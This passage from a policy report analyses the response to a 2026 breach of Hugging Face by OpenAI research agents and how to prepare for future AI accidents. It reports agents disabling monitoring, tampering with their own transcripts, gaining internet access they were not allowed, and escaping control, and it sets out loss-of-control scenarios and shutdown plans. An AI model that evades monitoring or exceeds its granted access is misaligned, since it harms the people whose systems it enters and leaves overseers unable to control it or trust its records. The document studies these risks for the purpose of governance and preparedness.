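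ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports two other moves that week. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, was sponsoring it in the House. The AI Kill Switch Act dates from July. ABC News also notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have often failed in Congress.

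Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

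OpenAI then had another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. In response, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

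On the 30th Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing, which Altman had declined to attend. Hawley wanted AI developers to be liable for damage, and summed this up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that existing negligence and consumer law might cover some cases. He urged them to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if nobody can prove it was careless.

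The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The lack of a party split matters because a partisan argument about China could easily have ended the discussion of OpenAI.

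### October to December

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He cited the July breach and OpenAI's later admission that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to children and other users of ChatGPT.

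Also in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. The White House accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies have promised more outside checking than chemical companies did when they launched Responsible Care, which at first let each firm assess itself. But as long as the commitments are voluntary, the accord lacks the threat that made nuclear operators take their inspectors seriously.

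### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that the breach was the reason. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September and said little else, according to *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that the investigation also covers METR, the group that reviewed the breach. The agency sent subpoenas in October, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026).

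The start date of the FTC's investigation is unclear. Capelouto and Gold put it "earlier this year", and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post summarising CBS and ABC reports, puts it in the summer, so the investigation may have begun before the breach. Bot Mutiny notes that neither network described the conduct the agency was examining. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, writes that the investigation came "amid" scrutiny of AI security incidents, which gives the timing but not a cause.

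### Which responses did the breach cause?

The table sorts the main responses by the reasons people gave for them. Where nobody gave a clear reason, the last column is a judgement.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure, report and outside review | 21 July to 26 August | Direct |
| Demands from 15 states, Alabama's investigation | August | Direct |
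| Campaigners' lawsuit | 29 September | Direct |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Main reason, with later failures of monitoring |
| Hawley's investigation and hearing | September | One reason, with warnings about human extinction |
| OpenAI's stronger safeguards | August | One reason, with the abilities of Astra |
| Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta | After 21 July | Probable |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September | Later incident, though July may have made staff more cautious |
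| White House accord, Amodei's call | September | Followed it, cause unclear |
| Open letter from employees | 28 July | Followed it, probably already planned |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Not established |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the company was strengthening its safeguards in response to the breach and, separately, to what its model Astra could do. ITPro reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model had crossed a critical threshold in hacking ability, and that Astra was not the model that broke into Hugging Face.

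The responses with the clearest link to the breach came mostly from people who already had the power to act. An attorney general can demand records without waiting for Congress, and campaigners can sue under an old computer-access law. Broader proposals, such as a slowdown or a ban, had several causes and had supporters before July. This pattern roughly fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows and resembles the aftermath of Deepwater Horizon.

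The federal government's response was surprisingly mild compared with June, when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline after only a report of weak safeguards. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company, but nothing public suggests that the government ordered OpenAI to suspend a model. Possible reasons are that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model and that OpenAI had deactivated it, whereas customers were already using Anthropic's models. Still, the two cases suggest that officials' response to an AI incident may depend as much on who is involved and which powers are convenient to use as on the harm.

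### Public opinion before and after

Polls taken before and after July show little sign that the breach changed public opinion much. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed from March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the poll of 1,277 people had a margin of error of three percentage points, so the rise since August could be due to chance.

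Americans were already worried, and by September many wanted AI companies to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Both polls followed the breach, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, so nobody can separate the effects of the three. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about the chief executives' calls.

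The breach was the most famous case of AI agents acting on their own, but one poll result suggests that people had not come to see it as the typical AI danger. Two months afterwards, Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about how serious the danger from AI is, as they did before the breach. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.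 That gap is about as wide as the partisan gap over the coronavirus in March 2020, though the questions were different.

Neither party has yet claimed AI as its issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control.

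### Europe and China

There is little evidence of an official response in Europe or China. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain, but linked it to that week's warnings about AI rather than to the July breach. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact in November, he cited a cyberattack on a British ministry.

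In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents as part of a wider dialogue on AI. The channel looks like a more natural response to the breach, since a government might well want to know if another country's agents had escaped. But the United States could deal with this breach alone, as with Three Mile Island, because an American company's agents had broken into an American-based company.

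### Disclosure and blame

Research on companies suggested that OpenAI would disclose what others were bound to find out and hide the rest. Hugging Face was already investigating the intrusion, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret for long, and it admitted this role one day after finding the evidence. But OpenAI also published information that outsiders could not easily have found, including the signs its staff had missed in May and June. Cruise, by contrast, had left the worst part of its robotaxi crash out of its reports to the regulator.

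OpenAI was not fully candid. For example, the instructions were missing, and the outside reviewers were asked to study only one week. Altman also stayed away from the hearing. Even so, the prediction was too pessimistic about the first five weeks. One likely reason is that OpenAI had fairly little to lose by being honest. Nobody had died, and Hugging Face did not act as if it was preparing to sue. In OpenAI's own announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

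The research was more accurate about blame. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, much as Union Carbide's chairman had argued after Bhopal. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta gave his argument some support. Birkland's finding about oil spills also fits, since OpenAI's critics repeatedly named the Hugging Face breach while the company's spokesmen preferred to discuss risks across the industry.

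At least in public, the people nearest the break-in did not take the blame, contrary to expectation. Officials pursued OpenAI and Altman rather than the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Perhaps this was because prosecutors had no death to explain, or because OpenAI did not want to draw attention to an employee whose decision would raise questions about its procedures.

People also drew lessons that supported what they already favoured, as the pessimists about warning shots would expect. Delangue, whose company distributes open models, said the breach proved that AI safety needed openness and broad access to AI for defenders. OpenAI, which sells advanced models, said defenders needed such models to find weaknesses first. Sanders wanted a ban. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot for us and the world", and all three could see it as a warning while disagreeing about what to do.

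### Party division and fading attention

Four months after the breach, American politicians and voters had not split over it by party as they did over COVID-19, although Republican voters were less worried than Democratic ones. Republican attorneys general acted first, a Democratic one filed the largest lawsuit, and senators from both parties questioned OpenAI. Republicans disagreed more sharply among themselves. Hawley and the 15 attorneys general wanted to restrain a company, while the president opposed slowing the industry.

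This may not last. The government never asked ordinary people to do anything about the breach, whereas during the pandemic it told them to close their shops and stay at home. A law that raised prices or cancelled data centres would give the parties something more concrete to disagree about.

Official attention grew from a letter in August to a Senate hearing in September and California's lawsuit in November, although a simple reading of Downs's cycle might suggest that it would fade by the autumn. Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's further troubles helped sustain it by giving officials new reasons to return to the subject. These smaller alarms seem to have made the breach look like part of a trend, as Kingdon would expect. Four months is still too short for a verdict by Birkland's two-year measure.

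### An event with no deaths

The breach is a weak test of how societies would respond to a serious AI accident because it lacked most of what makes a disaster hard to handle. No city lost power and no bank stopped paying, so people had no reason to panic, hoard fuel or help their neighbours. There were no bereaved families to demand compensation. OpenAI itself identified its agents as the source within a week of the attack's peak, and OpenAI is an American company, so no government had to decide whether to retaliate against a foreign state on poor evidence. Hugging Face also had skilled security staff who stopped the intrusion, and many hospitals and small water companies have no such staff.

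A deadly accident would probably bring at least as many investigations and lawsuits as the break-in did, and sooner. It is much less safe to assume that the companies involved would be as candid. If the agents had shut down a hospital, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a far stronger reason to keep the missed alert of 27 June out of a public report, and nobody would have offered polite thanks as Hugging Face did. Political parties might also fight sharply over a deadly accident, which they didn't do over the break-in because most voters had so little at stake.

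The breach is more informative about whether a company learns from a narrow escape, since that does not depend on anyone dying. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI announced stronger controls in August, but in September one of its models still gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The company's reaction was very different, though, because in June its staff had looked at an alert and let the test continue, while in September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

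## How would an AI accident differ from earlier disasters?

On the first day, people would probably behave much as they did in earlier disasters, but five features of AI could change the later response. Investigators might struggle to trace the harm, and nobody could recall an open-weight model that had caused it. Economies depend on AI, and defenders may need it to stop an attack. AI might also advance faster than legislators can respond. Most of these features make strong limits on AI less likely, although computer records and the small number of leading developers would make them more likely. The rest of this section is inference, except where it describes past events.

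### Tracing the harm

Attribution means establishing which system, and which person, company or state, caused the harm. With AI agents, different organisations hold different parts of the evidence, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*. The victim can see what an agent did but not whose model was running it. The company hosting the model has records of each exchange and the customer's account. But it cannot see what the agent did elsewhere, so it does not know which records to search.

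In July 2026, Hugging Face could not identify the AI model behind an intrusion. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but still did not know whether they came from a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It found out only because OpenAI, which was separately investigating odd behaviour in its own test, got in touch, as a criminal would not have done, and the two companies compared what they knew.

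Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that are still active. Somebody plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, in material the agent will read. When the agent passes the phrase to its model, it appears in the records of the company hosting the model. The police or another authorised body then asks AI companies to search for the phrase within a short period, and the company that finds it can identify the account. Since a malicious operator could filter out odd phrases, the researchers also hid signals in information the agent needs for its task. In their tests, the simple phrases worked almost every time when nobody tried to evade them. But the method needs the companies' cooperation, and it does not cover operators who run a model on their own machines. It might help with the agent escape, if the agents still relied on their developer's servers, but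 perhaps not with the open-weight attack.

Records can also be missing or false. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and the firms using their agents may have information nobody else can see, so investigators could depend on the companies they suspect. Agents may also interfere with the records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

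Even so, tracing an AI accident to its source would often be easier than tracing the origin of COVID-19. OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the breach peaked. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for single incidents. They worry mainly about having too many incidents to investigate, but a serious accident would get all the investigators it needed.

Investigators may know which systems were involved in an accident long before they know why the harm happened. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Regulators could obtain the trading records, but they took nearly five months to publish an explanation, which centred on one large automated sale. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it. A market cascade involving AI agents would be even harder to explain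 because, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out, responsibility becomes difficult to assign when agents trigger one another's actions.

Each party would have time to settle on the account that suited it if investigators were slow to trace the harm to its source. If they quickly traced it to one developer, restrictions on that developer would become much more likely, though its rivals might escape them.

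### Models that nobody can recall

In 1937 the Food and Drug Administration recovered nearly all of the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide, and in 2023 Cruise recalled all its robotaxis to change their software. Neither remedy exists for an open-weight model, which has "no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The spread of these models is hard to track (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026), so officials might not know who had copies. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

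After the attack with the open-weight model, governments could therefore restrict only future releases. British and American government bodies have acknowledged that restricting releases is one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

The problem would also apply to accidents caused by closed models, because open-weight models soon catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. If the agent escape revealed a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model, and Congress took eight months to pass a law, as it did after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, an open-weight model might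 have the same skill before the law passed.

At any given moment, though, only a few companies have the most capable models. Training one takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a government can find out who is doing it. Regulating a few developers is much easier than regulating everyone who has already downloaded a model. With open weights, it is more urgent to act before a model's release because new restrictions are less useful afterwards. After an accident involving such a model, governments would probably spend more on defences, one of the few things they could still control.

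### Dependence on AI

Governments find it easier to give up a dangerous technology when they don't need it much, which is partly why Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima and France did not. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A general halt to AI after an accident would threaten that investment, shareholders' savings, and the many firms that use AI services every day.

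Governments that cannot do without an industry have a strong reason to make it safer, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 suggests that their dependence does not have to prevent reform. No large economy could function without banks, so governments rescued them and then made them hold more capital.

Regulators can suspend one product while customers use others. After two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, and airlines flew other aircraft. A business that relied on one developer's model could often switch to a competitor's. Suspension would be much harder if investigators found a fault common to all the leading models, since suspending them all would be more like grounding every aircraft.

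Dependence on AI therefore makes limits on particular models or uses more likely than a general pause. The accident could change this if it frightened investors away. A shrinking industry would have less money for lobbying, but politicians might relax the rules to revive it.

### Defence that needs AI

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its intruder's actions with commercial AI models. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that the commercial model Hugging Face had tried came from a leading American company.

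Trying to stop an AI accident by shutting down every advanced model could deprive defenders of their tools in the middle of an attack. A ban on open-weight models would have taken away the one Hugging Face used. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in keeping such models available, but it also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Attackers benefit too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a later version, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

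Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in computing, because AI can speed up both. They are less hopeful about biology. AI might help design a vaccine as quickly as a virus, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. For similar reasons, Barnett and Scher doubt that investing heavily in defence would be enough (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

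Defenders' need for AI is therefore a good reason to exempt hospitals and security teams from some limits, but a weaker reason to build more powerful models as fast as possible, since Hugging Face managed with a model that anyone could download. After an accident, though, companies could cite defenders' real needs to oppose limits that would hardly affect those defenders.

### The speed of AI and the speed of law

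The table shows how long some earlier reforms took and when a similar response would arrive if a serious AI accident happened on 1 January 2027.

| Reform | Time from the event to adoption | Same delay after the imagined accident |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | 6 weeks | February 2027 |
| Nuclear treaties after Chernobyl | 5 months | June 2027 |
| American drug law of 1938 | 8 months | September 2027 |
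| Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | 17 months | Spring 2028 |
| Pandemic treaty | More than 5 years | 2032 |

In all these cases a reform passed, and most built on older proposals, so a typical delay would be longer. Reforms can also take more time to come into force after they are adopted, and the pandemic treaty is not yet in force.

Whether such delays matter depends on how fast AI improves. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

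They changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of such an AI researcher before 2029. Their main new evidence was an assessment by METR, which led them to estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Since their forecasts moved so far in three months, they could also move back.

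Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without a large increase in computing power. Erdil thinks there is not enough evidence to be confident that they could.

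Chan and colleagues find evidence both for and against the idea that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Discoveries may become harder to make, and experiments need computing power, data and time. But historical estimates suggest that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if nothing else held it back.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would probably come after AI had taken over much of AI research. Legislators would be writing rules for the systems that caused the accident while companies were already using very different systems. If Erdil's median is right, even a treaty that took as long as the pandemic treaty would come eight years before full automation.

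Governments that felt short of time would probably rely on executive orders and existing powers, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. With rapid AI progress, accidents might also happen close enough together to look like a trend.

### Leaders at risk

Another reason for hope is that political leaders and chief executives would be in danger themselves. Union Carbide's chairman lived on a different continent from the people his company's gas killed in Bhopal, but nobody could count on escaping the consequences if far more capable AI systems got out of control. American and Soviet leaders had a similar reason to set up their hotline, because a nuclear war would have endangered them too.

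This helps only if leaders believe in the danger, and President Trump has repeatedly dismissed it. Fear can also lead to conflict. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seemed about to turn its lead in AI into a decisive military advantage, its rivals might threaten or attack it first. A leader who feared both runaway AI and a foreign victory might decide that preventing the foreign victory was more urgent.

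### The four accidents compared

The entries below are judgements about the imagined accidents. "Interests" means the extent to which the leading governments would want the same thing.

| Accident | Visibility | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Available remedy | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escape | Blackout obvious, agents hidden | Days or weeks with good records | Severe | Shutdown and repair, but copies might survive | Shared on warnings, divided on limits |
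| Open-weight attack | Obvious in hospitals | Perhaps never | Possible | Better security, no recall | Shared against criminals, divided on open models |
| Market cascade | Mostly on screens | Systems known, cause disputed | Worldwide | Trading pauses and limits under existing law | Closely aligned |
| Targeting error | Very high | State known, machine's part disputed | Between two states | Better records and human checks | Opposed |

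The agent escape comes closest to what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports his prediction that an AI attack on the energy supply could bring down the financial system or power grids. Hinton expects it in 2026 or 2027 and thinks it would make world leaders other than Trump "sit up and take notice". Such an attack probably would get their attention, but the emergency would be hard to manage. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. They judged that existing institutions could partly handle AI-assisted cyberattacks but were much less prepared for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. These ratings are the team's own informed opinion.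 The likely result is a confused first week, followed by a duty to give warning, a narrow law on shutdowns and a long argument about the next generation of models.

After the open-weight attack, governments would probably pay for hospital security and hunt for the criminals, but disagree about restricting future releases. If investigators never identified the model, its developer could deny that its model was used, and the case for restricting open weights would rest on suspicion.

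After the market cascade, regulators could act before anyone agreed on the cause. In 2010, they introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares about a month after the crash, long before they had explained it. International rules on trading and lending would probably follow.

After the targeting error, the army responsible could correct its records and require more careful human checks without consulting anyone. It would also control most of the evidence. The victims' government would probably demand an international inquiry but probably wouldn't get one.

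### An illustrative estimate

An AI accident might lead governments to agree on limits for AI. Simple arithmetic can show which obstacle to agreement matters most, but not how likely agreement really is. If there is a 0.7 chance that investigators convincingly trace the harm to an AI system, a 0.5 chance that the leading governments then favour limits, and a 0.2 chance that those governments then agree with one another, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07, or 7 per cent. More hopeful assumptions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give 0.315, or about 32 per cent.

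| Outcome | Cautious assumptions | Hopeful assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody convincingly traces the harm to AI | 30% | 10% |
| They do, but leading governments do not favour limits | 35% | 27% |
| Governments favour limits but do not agree with one another | 28% | 31.5% |
| Governments agree on limits | 7% | 31.5% |

Each chance assumes the step before it has happened. The 0.2, for example, is the chance that governments agree once they already want limits after an accident they blame on AI. They would presumably be less likely to agree in an ordinary year. All six inputs are assumptions, and no study of past disasters provides them.

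The last step, reaching an agreement, affects the result most. The cautious case gives 7 per cent. This rises to 9 per cent if only the chance of tracing the harm is raised to 0.9, to 9.8 per cent if only the chance that governments favour limits is raised to 0.7, and to 17.5 per cent if only the chance of agreement is raised to 0.5. The last increase is partly larger because the chance of agreement rises furthest, but adding just 0.1 to each chance in turn also helps most at the last step. With a 0.2 chance of agreement, even perfect attribution and unanimous support for limits would produce an agreement only one time in five.

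The estimate leaves out some better outcomes. Governments might each limit AI on their own, or take the easier step of agreeing to warn one another without limiting anything. They might also act before attribution is complete, as financial regulators did in 2010. But the estimate also assumes no deadline. If an agreement had to come within a year to be useful, as the shorter forecasts suggest, the chance of reaching one in time would be even lower.

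## What preparation would improve the response?

The most useful preparation for a serious AI accident would be for governments to decide who can order a shutdown, introduce that person to the engineers who would carry it out, and hold exercises until both know what tends to go wrong. This work would be dull but cost little. A written plan is no substitute, because organisations have often written plans mainly to reassure people. New American laws on reporting AI incidents will probably help investigators more than rescuers, since most of the reporting deadlines are too long for an emergency that develops within hours.

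### Planning that has worked

Quarantelli argued for decades that the process of planning matters more than the document. People who have planned together know whom to ring and what the other organisation can do. In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston's hospitals and ambulance crews had rehearsed for mass casualties. They were also lucky that medical tents stood near the finish line and several major trauma centres were close by.

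Exercises help only if somebody acts on what they reveal. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans. When Katrina arrived thirteen months later, they had not finished arranging transport for residents without cars.

Informing the public promptly also matters. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed the research on warnings in 1990, found that people respond best to messages that are specific, consistent and frequent, and that warnings very rarely cause panic. Most people check a warning with someone else before they act, so one announcement is usually not enough. Quarantelli's colleague Russell Dynes objected to plans modelled on military command, which treat the public as helpless or unruly. He thought planners should support what people already do for one another.

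This evidence comes mostly from comparing cases. Cities that plan well may simply be better run, so nobody can say how many lives a particular exercise saves.

Planners can also prepare for the wrong disaster. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that federal emergency planners used were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues would instead start from what a government must be able to do across many different accidents. In their small pilot, coordination seemed useful in nearly every case but rarely enough on its own. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when they counted only measures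 that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for restricting AI models already in use.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody really knows how to control. Planners may write them in good faith. The plans reassure the public or a regulator, often by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. For example, American civil defence planners proposed moving city dwellers to the countryside before a nuclear war, much as if a hurricane were coming.

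Clarke also examines the oil industry's plan for Prince William Sound, in which the industry promised to have equipment at a spill within five hours. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, the barge that should have carried the equipment was out of service, and the equipment took more than twice that long to arrive. Crews recovered about 14 per cent of the oil. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, in force when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, mentioned walruses, which do not live there, and its list of advisers included a scientist who had died in 2005.

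A few questions help to tell a fantasy document from a usable plan:

- Has anybody carried out the hardest step, at full scale and at an inconvenient time?
- Do the people and equipment in the plan exist, and do those people know that it depends on them?
- How large an accident would make the plan useless?
- What went wrong in the last exercise, and what changed afterwards?
- Would the plan still work if people behaved as they have before, for instance by leaving without being told to, as families did near Three Mile Island?

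A developer that promises to switch off its agents within minutes should have tested the shutdown on a working day with customers connected. It should also have a plan for copies on other companies' computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

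### Triggers and shutdowns

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and alert other countries. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would have a formal role in the response.

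Much depends on how lawmakers word the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a scale of warning levels. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, signs that a system is deliberately hiding what it does, and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and attempts to restore it fail. The scale is useful for following a trend, but a duty officer could argue for hours about what "widespread" means. It is much easier to establish that a developer's agents are running on computers the developer does not control.

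Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose treating loss of control, stolen models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction as emergencies even before anyone is hurt. Their precedent is the rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. They tested their criteria on ten incidents, some partly imagined. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm that builds up from many small events.

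The right kind of shutdown depends on the accident. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents that nobody intends, like the pauses that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. These would suit the market cascade. If an AI system actively resists, he recommends that officials escalate in steps, from closer monitoring and isolation to cutting networks and, in the worst case, electricity, and that they keep the restrictions until they have dealt with the system itself, because a surviving copy could start again. He adds that officials will order a shutdown more readily if the country can withstand it, so emergency food stocks and spare power supplies are part of preparing for an AI accident.

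Different organizations' plans can also conflict. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do if a given event occurred (Mengesha, 2026). The registry's staff could then notice, say, that a hospital's plan relied on a model that its developer planned to switch off. Companies underinvest in this work because they bear the cost while everybody benefits, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds and lose them if they fail to act as promised. Without regular drills, though, the registry could fill up with fantasy documents.

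### Ready-drafted agreements and direct lines

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements before they are willing to sign them. They cite the plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before governments adopted the measure in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a fixed core of duties, optional parts that governments can match to the accident, and enforcement through existing bodies. For the agent escape, the core might require a government to warn others within hours and preserve the evidence, while an optional part could cover sending engineers. The atomic energy agency's guidelines served a similar purpose after Chernobyl.

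Direct lines between governments would be most valuable before anyone knew who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which 50 participants, including current and former officials, played the American president's top security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening elsewhere. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. But they needed China's help at once if runaway AI agents were responsible, and they could hardly seek that help while confronting China. A week later in the story they learned that it was the agents, and in every exercise they wished for a back channel to Beijing.

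The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. In one exercise, they pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone network too. The exercises cannot predict what a real government would do, since the designers chose the story, but they are useful for finding missing tools. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September could be one of those tools if both sides staff and test it.

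### Investigators who do not prosecute

Under international aviation rules, investigators examine a crash to prevent future ones, and leave blame and liability to others. Gomez and colleagues note that the rules also cover near misses. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. It cannot make rules, but it publishes its recommendations, so the public can see when a regulator ignores one.

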